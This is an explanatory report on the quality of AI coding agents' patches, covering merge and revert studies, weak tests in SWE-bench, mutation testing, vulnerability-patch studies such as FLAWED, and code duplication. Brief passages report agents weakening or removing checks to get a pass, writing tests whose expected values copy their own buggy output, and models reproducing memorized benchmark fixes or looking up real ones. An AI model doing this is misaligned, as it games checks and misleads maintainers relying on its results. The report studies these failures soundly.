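The study's age is a bigger problem. Its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result describes agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to the LessWrong post, nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models. More recent evidence measures something slightly different. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all had a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7% on its Senior SWE-Bench, which scores taste as well as success. Each model had 33 tasteful solutions,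 but only 13 tasks were common to all three. Newer models clearly still struggled with quality, at least on that benchmark's tasks, but the score does not show what maintainers would do with the patches.

There is also indirect evidence of improvement. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that recent models speed developers up materially. According to METR, this kind of trial has become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of it, which probably hid some of the speed-up. The newer data do not show that maintainers would now accept more AI patches unchanged, since developers can save time even with patches that need repairs.

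The 24-point gap shows that a well-known benchmark's tests let through many patches that maintainers would have sent back, and improvements in the models have not made those tests stricter. However, the gap should not be used to estimate how often a passing patch from a late-2026 agent is unacceptable.

### Whether AI changes are worse than human ones

METR's comparison with golden patches cannot settle this, because people and agents worked under very different conditions. Merge rates in live projects are another way to compare them. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 76.80% of 31,268 closed pull requests from agents and 82.82% of 6,135 from people. Both rates are far above the 40% in METR's study. In live projects, authors can revise their work, and developers choose which tasks to hand to an agent.

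Unlike METR's maintainers, these reviewers could often see who or what had written the change. A study of infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and networks, suggests that this may matter. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) separated agent pull requests that disclosed the agent's involvement from those that did not. Projects merged 87.4% of the undisclosed ones, 76.3% of the disclosed ones and 78.9% of human pull requests, but these groups came from different mixes of projects. Within the same repository, the merge rate for undisclosed agent changes was 4.0 percentage points below the human rate, and the rate for disclosed changes was 10.4 points below it. Prejudice against AI could explain some of the difference between disclosed and undisclosed changes, but so could differences in the work, since people who disclose an agent may be using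 it for other things.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (December 2025) counts the issues in 320 pull requests with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. The average AI pull request had 10.83 issues, about 1.7 times as many as the 6.45 in the average human one. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, readability problems were more than three times as common, and concurrency and dependency errors were about twice as common. Human pull requests had more spelling errors and slightly more testability problems, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*.

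These figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer, and its post both relies on that kind of tool for the findings and recommends it as a remedy. A finding is only a comment by the tool and may not be a real bug, and the severity ratings give some reason for doubt. Help Net Security lists 341 critical issues per 100 AI pull requests and 240 per 100 human ones. If "critical" had its ordinary meaning, the average human change to these projects would contain more than two critical faults. Critical and major issues make up about three quarters of all findings in both groups, which suggests that the tool applies its most severe labels freely.

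CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request rather than per line, and a larger change can contain more issues. In the infrastructure study, the median human pull request changed 71 lines and the median disclosed agent pull request changed 247. If CodeRabbit's sample had a similar size gap, size alone could explain much of the difference in issue counts.

CodeRabbit acknowledges that its authorship labels are uncertain too. It treated a pull request as human if it found no sign of AI, and such signs are often missing. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) by the agent Claude Code. Searching for the agent's own account, the signal most adoption studies rely on, found only 3.3% of them. Hidden AI work in the human group would normally make the two groups look more alike, so CodeRabbit may have understated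 a real difference. The same labeling problem affects nearly all the research on live projects.

### What happens after the merge

Reverts and later bug fixes are better evidence of real trouble than a tool's comments, because somebody had to find a problem in the change and act on it. A merge doesn't guarantee that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes that agents wrote to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

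*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared agent and human pull requests by looking for later pull requests that repaired a merged one. The researchers started with fixes that touched the same file within 30 days. Two of them labelled a sample by hand, and a language model judged the rest. Most of the candidates turned out to be repairing something else. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The same agent opened about 70% of the pull requests that fixed agent merges, so the repairs did not fall mainly on people.

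Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, so their data cover newer agents than most of this research does. Developers and agents changed or deleted AI-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones, but the rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher for AI-written lines (95% interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

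Other researchers found that merged agent pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as human ones, or less so. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 of each from popular Python projects, and most of the differences were not significant.

Part of the conflict comes from how studies classify later changes to the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated five published designs on one set of 2,802 pull requests. When they followed Xia and Miller's design and sorted later changes mainly by keywords in the commit message, AI-written code needed corrective changes at 0.68 times the human rate. When language models did the sorting, the rate was 1.37 times the human rate. Neither difference was statistically significant, but 1.37 is more believable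 because the language models' labels agreed with human judgement much better than the keywords did. It is also not far from Xia and Miller's 1.49.

Reverts, in which a project undoes a change, vary more between agents than between agents and people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted them over 90 days:

| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
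| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Human | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the revert rates for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human rate. Kraishan detected reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses changes that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it can count the revert of an unrelated change to the same file. More than half of the agent pull requests came from repositories outside the set that supplied the human ones, so Codex's low rate may partly reflect the projects and tasks people used it for. Xia and Miller estimated a revert rate 1.42 times the human rate, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so the true rate could be lower or higher than the human one.

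Together, these studies make it more likely than not that merged code from 2025's agents needed somewhat more bug fixing than human code in the same projects. The extra risk was small in absolute terms. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues put it at about 1.3 percentage points within a month. That is much smaller than the gap METR found, but the results are compatible because METR's maintainers judged every patch that passed the tests, including many that a project would have sent back, while the later studies include only merged patches.

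The low rate of later fixes therefore does not show that review is unnecessary. Xia and Miller found that for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, the rate of later changes to AI-written lines, relative to human-written ones, was about 6% higher. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways, and the researchers' statistical model explained only a small part of the variation between projects. But the association is what we would expect if reviewers were catching some of what the tests had missed.

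## Wrong behaviour that the tests do not reach

METR's maintainers rejected some passing patches because the code did not fix the issue or had bugs. Such faults can occur even in single-threaded programs. The tests may omit the input that breaks the patch, or compare output too loosely to catch errors. The patch may hide a symptom without fixing its cause, or fix one code path that leads to the fault but not another. If an agent misunderstood the task, any tests it wrote may check for the wrong behaviour. GitHub's guide to reviewing agent pull requests warns of code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong". Its first example is an off-by-one error in pagination, the splitting of a long list into pages.

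### A pagination bug with full coverage

Suppose the web shop wants to list a customer's past orders ten to a page, with a "Next" link if there are more to see. An agent writes this function:

```python
def page(orders, number, size=10):
    if number < 1:
        raise ValueError("pages start at 1")
    start = (number - 1) * size
    end = start + size
    last = len(orders) - 1
    return orders[start:end], end < last
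```

Python numbers list items from 0, and `orders[start:end]` takes the items from position `start` up to, but not including, `end`. Page 1 therefore shows the orders at positions 0 to 9. The function's second return value determines whether the page gets a "Next" link.

The agent compared `end` with the position of the last order as if `end` were the last position on the page, but `end` is the first position after the page. If a customer has 21 orders, the last one is at position 20, and `end` is also 20 on page 2. The comparison `20 < 20` is false, so the link disappears and the customer cannot reach the last order. Customers with 11 or 31 orders have the same problem. The correct comparison is `end <= last`.

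The agent also writes three tests, with an imaginary customer who has 25 orders:

```python
orders = list(range(25))

def test_first_page():
    assert page(orders, 1) == (orders[0:10], True)

def test_last_page():
    assert page(orders, 3) == (orders[20:25], False)

def test_page_zero():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        page(orders, 0)
```

All three pass. A coverage tool, which records the lines that run during the tests, reports 100% for this function. Branch coverage, which also counts whether each `if` has been both true and false, is 100% too. The faulty line ran twice and gave the right answer both times, because `<` and `<=` give different results only when `end` equals `last`. For this customer `last` is 24, while `end` is 10 on page 1 and 30 on page 3, so neither test covers that case.

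Low coverage is informative, because a line that no test runs is certainly untested. High coverage shows only that the lines ran.

### Counting the faults that the tests catch

Mutation testing is a more demanding measure of a test suite. A tool damages the program with one small change at a time and checks whether any test fails. The mutation score is the share of changes that the tests catch.

The table shows six such changes to `page` and three versions of the tests. "Results ignored" means the first two tests call the function but do not check what it returns. "Wrong test added" means the original three tests plus one with a wrong expected value.

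| Change to the function | Tests as written | Results ignored | Wrong test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| `number < 1` becomes `number <= 1` | caught | caught | caught |
| `number - 1` becomes `number + 1` | caught | missed | caught |
| `start + size` becomes `start - size` | caught | missed | caught |
| `end < last` becomes `end > last` | caught | missed | caught |
| `end < last` becomes `end <= last` | missed | missed | caught |
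| `len(orders) - 1` becomes `len(orders) + 1` | missed | missed | caught |
| Mutation score | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Line coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tests fail to detect two changes to the agent's function, both of which affect the decision about the "Next" link. A developer who investigated these changes would find that the tests barely check that decision. One of the changes, `end <= last`, corrects the function, so the tests pass both with the bug and with its fix.

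When the tests do not check the results, they catch only the change that makes page 1 raise an error, because they pass as long as the program does not crash. Coverage stays at 100%, since the same lines run whether or not a test checks the output.

The last column shows what can happen if the agent responds to the two misses. The agent adds a test for page 2 of a customer with 21 orders, which is the right input. The expected value should be `True`, but the agent will write `False` if it still treats `end` as the last position on the page, or if it runs its own code and copies the output. With `False` as the expected value, the tests catch all six changes, but the customer still cannot see the last order. If someone later corrects the comparison, this test will fail and make the correction look wrong.

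A perfect mutation score therefore shows that the tests detect changes in the code, but not that their expected values are right. Those values must come from a source other than the code, such as a person who counts the orders. GitHub's advice to require a test that fails on the old code would not help, because `page` is new and any test of it would fail on the old code.

Mutation testing scores a test suite by how many small, deliberate changes to the code it catches, but some of those changes do not affect behaviour. For whole numbers, `number <= 0` means the same as `number < 1`, so no test can catch that replacement, and somebody has to work out which of the uncaught changes matter. The score also applies only to the tests as they were when it was measured, and agents sometimes weaken or remove checks to get a pass.

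### What stronger tests found in SWE-bench

In 2025, two groups of researchers looked for inputs that SWE-bench's tests did not cover. The agents they studied are now old, so the error rates are out of date, but the gaps the researchers found were in tests that people had written for real projects.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write more tests based on each issue, the existing tests and the code. They ran the new tests on the program with the golden patch, then with an AI patch that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had a gap.

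One of the gaps was in seaborn, a library for drawing charts. An issue asked for its curve-fitting function to cope with missing values in the x and y data. One AI patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two then had different lengths. The lengths matched in the original test, which had values missing from both. When Yu and colleagues removed a value from x alone, the patched function stopped with an error. The function can also pair the wrong values without raising an error if x and y have the same number of missing values in different rows.

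The new tests exposed gaps in the existing tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks, the new tests exposed gaps for 23 tasks, and 170 of the 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages cover only tasks whose tests were already known to be weak, so they are not error rates for passing patches in general.

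The researchers also found a fault in the grading software, which reads test results from a text log. If a test's entry ran over two lines, the software could record the wrong name and lose the result, even when the test itself was correct. This and similar defects caused errors in the test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. The paper's headline figure of 345 wrongly accepted patches includes some that the researchers found only after repairing this part of the grader.

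Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, come closer to measuring an overall error rate. They took all 877 passing patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified and first ran every test in each project, which the benchmark does not do. These tests showed that 68 of the patches, or 7.8%, were wrong. In one, new code for encoding session data in an old format did not match the project's existing decoding code.

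They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the golden patch and fail with the AI patch, or the reverse. To rule out erratic tests, they ran each one 20 times with each patch. In these tests, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the golden patch.

A patch that behaves differently is not necessarily wrong, since a project may allow several behaviours. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these had raised the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what the software should do, which more tests would not reduce.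 METR's higher rejection rate is compatible with these figures because its maintainers also judged code quality.

Of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong, 11 fixed the reported issue but broke something else. One of these was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects a point in the plane if a coordinate is imaginary, but a user found that it also rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was turned off. With evaluation off, the function that finds a number's imaginary part returned something that Python treats as true, even for a real number. The golden patch corrected the comparison. The AI patch skipped the whole check whenever evaluation was off, so the user's example worked, but SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates too. No test covered that case.

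Another six of the 22 patches fixed only part of the issue. In scikit-learn, a clustering method failed if the user gave a certain setting as a fraction between 0 and 1. The bug was in several places, and the AI patch fixed only some of them, so some fractions still caused an error.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Stricter tests do not always make a benchmark more accurate, because a test can require something that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified found many such tests, including the one that required a function named `get_annotation`. Another task came from a pull request that fixed three separate issues in one SymPy function. The tests covered all three issues, but the task description covered only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

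At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 82. That is about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, even if the other 362 have no such flaws. Yu and colleagues found tests that were too weak in about 5% of the tasks. The two groups searched in different ways and neither search was complete, so we cannot conclude from these figures that unfair rejection is the more common error. Both kinds of error are common enough to change the ranking of agents whose scores are close.

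An unfair test can reject a correct patch and accept one from a model that remembers the original, so the errors do not simply cancel out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework involved, had added the parameter around version 4.1. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce a golden patch or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

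In everyday CI, unfair rejection is usually less of a problem because the author can see the failing test and argue that it is wrong. An agent can't do this with a benchmark's hidden tests.

### When the test is a single attack

A report of a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can use, usually includes an input that triggers it. Checking that the patched program no longer crashes on that input is a weak test of the fix, because it covers only one input and a program can avoid a crash and still do the wrong thing.

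Testing a patch against one attack can miss others that still work. *P2Patch* (2026) generated patches that blocked a known attack, then looked for other attacks that reached the same vulnerability. In 41% of runs, the researchers found an attack that got past a patch despite the original being blocked. They confirmed each bypass by running it.

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of loose oracles, which are checks that accept some incorrect code. The researchers gave agents 112 real security bugs from 84 projects, then ran the agents' patches against the tests that maintainers had added with their own fixes. Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time.

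To fix a crash in PHP, a patch in the style the agents used raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. PHP's existing tests all passed, and only the maintainers' new test exposed the problem. The researchers call a patch that blocks the crash and leaves the flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people will believe the problem is solved.

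Some of the patches that failed the maintainers' tests may have been correct. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the test it added clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark counted the fix as a failure. The agents' success rate also depended on the set-up, rising by 20 percentage points on C and C++ bugs when they were told how to build and test the code.

People also write incomplete security fixes. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines vulnerabilities in open-source software that took more than one patch to fix. In one case the complete fix came 18 days late. In another, the first patch added a check on device names that introduced a new vulnerability, and a later patch corrected the check. A human fix that stops an attack therefore needs the same scrutiny as one from an agent.

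### The FLAWED study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a much larger experiment, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, Spring AI (a framework for building AI applications) and Google's Gemini CLI coding agent. All six had become public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

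A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the vulnerability and did not wrongly change the application's behaviour. The researchers gave each model a single attempt, let it revise its patch with the help of a validator, or let it explore freely. They also wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, some with accurate information and some with a wrong account of the cause or the fix. They ran each combination 20 times, which produced 6,480 patches, and excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the real fix.

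1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

- 26.0% met the definition of success.
- 20.1% closed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

Accurate guidance raised the success rate only to 31%, while wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. An agent that starts from a mistaken bug report is therefore much less likely to succeed, even if it can run tests.

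More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, user input could reach an expression evaluator that could run an attacker's commands. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input so that the evaluator would not treat them as commands. This can stop the reported attack, but another input may still get through. A sound fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one that cannot run such commands. 1Password reports that 17% of patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

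The exact rates may be unreliable because the two models graded the patches, including their own. The automated grades matched the researchers' own judgement only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique that cites the paper in detail.

The Linux vulnerability shows how a wrong oracle can affect such a study. The graders took the kernel maintainers' fix as the right answer, but that fix contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. Of the 783 AI patches, 248 had the same error, and the graders noticed it in only 24. The reference fix shared its error with the code being judged, as with the wrong test for `page`, and this made the models look better than they were. Mierczuk and colleagues reported the mistake themselves, which weakens the critique's charge of disinformation, although 1Password's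 summary left it out.

Other choices in FLAWED made the models look worse. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits. According to the review, some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack supplied with the report. The company has a stake in the question because it was OpenAI's partner in a project to patch open-source software, as Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, also criticises FLAWED for arithmetic errors and thin references to earlier work.

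The 86% and 26% figures come from different sets of patches, so the difference between them is not an error rate. They also measure different things. The 86% figure is close to what a project would see if its only new test were the reported attack, and Trail of Bits itself considers it far too generous as a measure of repair. To count toward the 26%, a patch had to stop every known attack and keep everything else working.

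FLAWED's main limitation is that it covers only six vulnerabilities. The researchers picked ones whose fixes involved several files, functions or code paths, and success rates varied considerably between them. Thousands of attempts show well how the models handled these six, but they are weak evidence of how the models would handle a typical bug. The study also had no comparison group of human programmers working under the same conditions.

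Wheeler also describes PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, which is a better guide to how often agents succeed. It is designed to stop models from relying on remembered fixes, and it checks that each patch removes the vulnerability itself and keeps the program working. Agents succeeded roughly half the time. The best one solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

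Checking patches this carefully takes a lot of work. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* has a separate category for patches that pass every automated check but do not correctly fix the vulnerability. Identifying these patches took so much manual work that the team ran each agent configuration only once.

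## Duplicated code

Better tests would catch faults like the missing "Next" link, but not the shop's `_clean`, which correctly repeats what `normalize_code` already does. Programmers call a stretch of code that repeats another, exactly or with changes, a code clone. (Several people submitting the same pull request is a different problem, because a maintainer can merge one and close the rest.)

### Why agents rewrite existing functions

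A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and many repositories exceed that limit. An agent therefore opens only a few files, usually after searching for likely words. In the shop, it might search for "clean" and find nothing, because the existing function has a different name. It could try other words, but every search adds another step and more text to read, while a new function takes two lines. The tests pass with the new function, so the agent gets no signal that it should have kept looking.

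*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents search for and reuse code. The researchers built 75 chains of five tasks on five Python libraries. The reference solution to each task calls functions from the library and, from the second task on, functions written in earlier tasks. The agent starts each task in a fresh session, with its own earlier code still in the repository. The task description lists the agent's earlier functions but never names the useful library functions. The researchers recorded which of these functions the agent read and which its new code called.

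Across eight combinations of model and agent software, agents read 83.6% of the relevant library functions in the first task and only 35.4% in the fifth, so limited searching explains part of the duplication. But agents also rewrote functions they had just read. They read almost all of their own earlier functions in every task, yet the share they called fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth. The share of task chains containing a rewritten function rose from 13.8% after one task to 50.8% after five, while pass rates barely changed.

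The researchers designed the tasks to offer functions worth reusing, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary pull requests contain clones. They counted a function as rewritten only if the original made at least three calls to other functions and the new code made at least 80% of the same calls. A small helper like `_clean` would not count, so the chains may contain more duplication than the study reports.

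Telling the agent which functions it has already written can help it reuse them. In a further test with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, the agent called 30.0% of its earlier functions when the task description did not mention them, and 67.8% when it listed their names and what they did. When given their full source code instead, the agent called 29.2%, no better than when given nothing. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, so the encouragement may explain some of the difference. With the list, the agent also explored less of the repository, and its reuse of library functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%.

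General instructions to write good code seem to help less. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements grew. It measured verbosity, the share of lines that were clones or matched known patterns of wasteful code. Prompts that asked for quality lowered initial verbosity by up to about a third, but it then grew as fast as without them.

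### The four types of clone

Researchers usually sort clones into four types. Take a function that adds up the prices in an order:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

| Type | What may differ from the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only spacing, line breaks and comments | The same code with a comment above the loop |
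| 2 | Also names, fixed values and data types | `prices` becomes `amounts` throughout |
| 3 | Also some statements, which someone has changed, added or removed | A new line in the loop writes each price to a log |
| 4 | All of the code, as long as it does the same thing | `return sum(prices)` |

The first three types describe how similar the code looks, which a tool can measure. Type 4 depends on behaviour, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of functions whether they behave the same, so Type 4 detectors rely on approximations.

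### How detectors find clones

A token-based detector splits the code into its smallest units, such as names, numbers and operators, and looks for long runs that occur twice. Splitting the code removes spacing and comments, so the detector finds Type 1 clones. Many of these tools also replace every name with the same placeholder, which makes Type 2 clones identical to the original. An added statement interrupts the run, so a Type 3 clone shows up only as shorter fragments, if at all. The detector misses `return sum(prices)` because that line shares almost no sequence of tokens with the loop.

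A syntax-tree detector parses the code into a tree, in which the loop is one branch and the addition inside it is a smaller branch. It then looks for branches that match or nearly match. One extra statement changes only a small part of the tree, so this method is better at finding Type 3 clones. It still misses most Type 4 clones, because a loop and a call to `sum` produce different trees.

An embedding-based detector uses a machine-learning model to turn each function into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to code with similar meaning. The detector compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. This can find Type 4 clones, but someone has to choose how similar two functions must be to count as clones. A strict threshold misses clones that look very different from the original, while a loose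 one flags functions that look alike but behave differently, such as the shop's pagination function before and after its one-character fix.

| Detector | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | found | found if the tool ignores names | found in fragments | missed |
| Syntax-tree | found | found | found if the changes are small | mostly missed |
| Embedding-based | found | found | usually found | sometimes found, with false alarms |

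Most tools also ignore short clones, because otherwise every simple loop would match another. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), for example, describes a duplicate detector that reports a pattern only if it spans more than 10 lines or occurs in at least three places. This tool would not report `_clean`, which is two lines long and has one duplicate.

### A fix that reaches only one copy

The shop's cart page has a function that checks how many items a customer wants. An agent later adds a "buy again" page and writes its own check:

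```python
# cart.py
def valid_quantity(n):
    return n <= 99

# reorder.py
def quantity_ok(amount):
    if amount > 99:
        return False
    return True
```

The functions return the same result for every whole number. Each one's tests check that it accepts 5 and rejects 100, and a maintainer merges the new page.

Months later, a customer puts −3 mugs at £20 each in the cart, and the shop takes £60 off the bill. A developer changes the first function to `return 1 <= n <= 99` and adds a test to check that it rejects −3.

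| Quantity | Both functions at the merge | `valid_quantity` after the fix | `quantity_ok` after the fix | Tested in `quantity_ok`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | accept | accepts | accepts | yes |
| 100 | refuse | refuses | refuses | yes |
| −3 | accept | refuses | accepts | no |

All the tests pass, including the new one, but customers can still order −3 mugs on the "buy again" page. A test that compared the two functions would have exposed the difference, but a developer who knew about both would probably have deleted one instead. If the agent had called `valid_quantity` from the start, the fix would have covered both pages.

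This kind of fault predates coding agents. In *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues examined commercial and open-source systems. They found that developers very often changed one copy of duplicated code but not the other, and that these changes caused a significant number of faults.

### Whether agents duplicate more than people

The evidence conflicts, partly because studies use different detectors. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found more redundancy in agents' work. Because measuring redundancy took so much computation, the study measured it in only 617 of the 3,858 pull requests it collected from popular Python projects. All 617 came from crewAI, a framework for building AI agents.

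For each of the 617, they used an embedding model to compare every new function with every function already in the repository. They excluded functions that the author had only moved or renamed. The score of a pull request *P* is its single closest match:

score(*P*) = max cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*)), over all new functions *f* and existing functions *g*

Here **v** is the vector that the model assigns to a function. The average score was 0.2867 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people. This difference is too large to attribute to chance.

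Because the score takes only the closest match in each pull request, it does not show that agents copied 29% of their code or duplicated 1.87 times as much. A pull request with ten new functions also has more chances of a high score than one with a single new function. Averages this low suggest that many pull requests scored close to zero, perhaps because they added no functions. If so, some of the difference may come from agents adding functions more often. The result does suggest that agents on this project more often wrote something close to existing code, but it needs repeating on other projects.

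Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments. Neutral was the most common label for comments on both agents' and people's pull requests. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often labelled neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's were more often labelled angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so redundancy builds up unnoticed.

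The tone of review comments is weak evidence that reviewers miss duplicated code. A careful reviewer can object to duplication in a neutral tone, for example by writing "Please use `normalize_code` here." The tone analysis also covered the full sample, whereas the redundancy scores came from one project, and the study did not check whether reviewers missed the duplicates it had found. The study does show that maintainers should not expect reviewers' irritation to reveal duplication.

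Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They identified AI-written code by developers' comments, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and matched it with code from the same repositories that predated the first such comment. Duplicated lines made up 14.29% of the AI-written code and 27.57% of the human code. Nearly all of the difference came from duplication across separate files.

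Both results may be right. Mao and colleagues used jscpd, a token-based tool that is good at finding copied and pasted text. Huang and colleagues expect people to produce mostly Type 1 and Type 2 clones, by copying and pasting, and language models to produce mostly Type 4. If they are right, a token-based tool would find most human clones and miss most AI ones. Neither study sorted its clones into types to test this. The studies also looked at different kinds of work, since much of Mao and colleagues' sample was chatbot code that developers had chosen to label.

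### More code, more findings

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in 206 Python repositories. They ran SonarQube, a tool that checks source code without running it, on each project before and after the merge. Most of the new issues were code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain. But only 190 of the pull requests, about 16%, added any issues that the tool could detect.

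Some agents' pull requests added more issues than others', mainly because they changed more code. Cursor's added 8.3 issues on average, Copilot's 2.2 and Devin's 1.0. The differences in issues per changed line were not statistically significant, although Cursor's median was still higher. The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether agents' fixes are worse than people's.

Duplicated lines stayed below 3% for every agent. The most common smell, with 212 cases, was repeating the same text where the code could have used one named constant, which is minor compared with duplicating a function. The low duplication rate is only mildly reassuring, since bug fixes usually need fewer new functions than features do, and SonarQube detects duplicates by matching tokens, so it can miss repeated logic that is written differently.

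*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Growth of the codebase explained most of the increase in warnings from code-checking tools, and Cursor had no significant effect on warnings beyond that. But the code became about 9% more complex than in the comparison projects.

Dividing the number of issues by the amount of code is a fair way to compare how carefully two agents write, but it can hide duplication. Suppose one patch adds 50 lines, and another does the same job in 100 because it rewrites functions the project already has. If each patch has one issue, the second has half as many issues per line, even though it leaves the project with more code to maintain.

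### GitClear's figures

GitClear, which sells tools for analysing developers' work, has published several reports on duplication. The latest covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear found that duplicated blocks of at least five lines had become 81% more common than before AI tools, and that moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse, had fallen by 70%.

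GitClear has a commercial interest in managers worrying about code quality. Its report also compares one period with another, so it cannot show that AI caused the change. Only a quarter of commits were AI-assisted, and hiring, deadlines and the mix of projects may also have changed. In *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, GitClear's chief executive, Harding (2026), lists some of the complications, including that senior engineers and start-ups tend to adopt AI first.

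GitClear's reports are also hard to reconcile with each other. An earlier one, also covered by LeadDev, found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks in 2024 alone, compared with 81% in the new report. The two probably count different things, so anyone quoting either number should say which measure it uses.

GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that heavy AI users generated nine times as much churn (code that developers rewrite or delete soon after writing it) as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much durable code. Their churn per durable line was therefore 0.9 to 2.25 times that of non-users, so most or all of the ninefold difference may come from writing more code.

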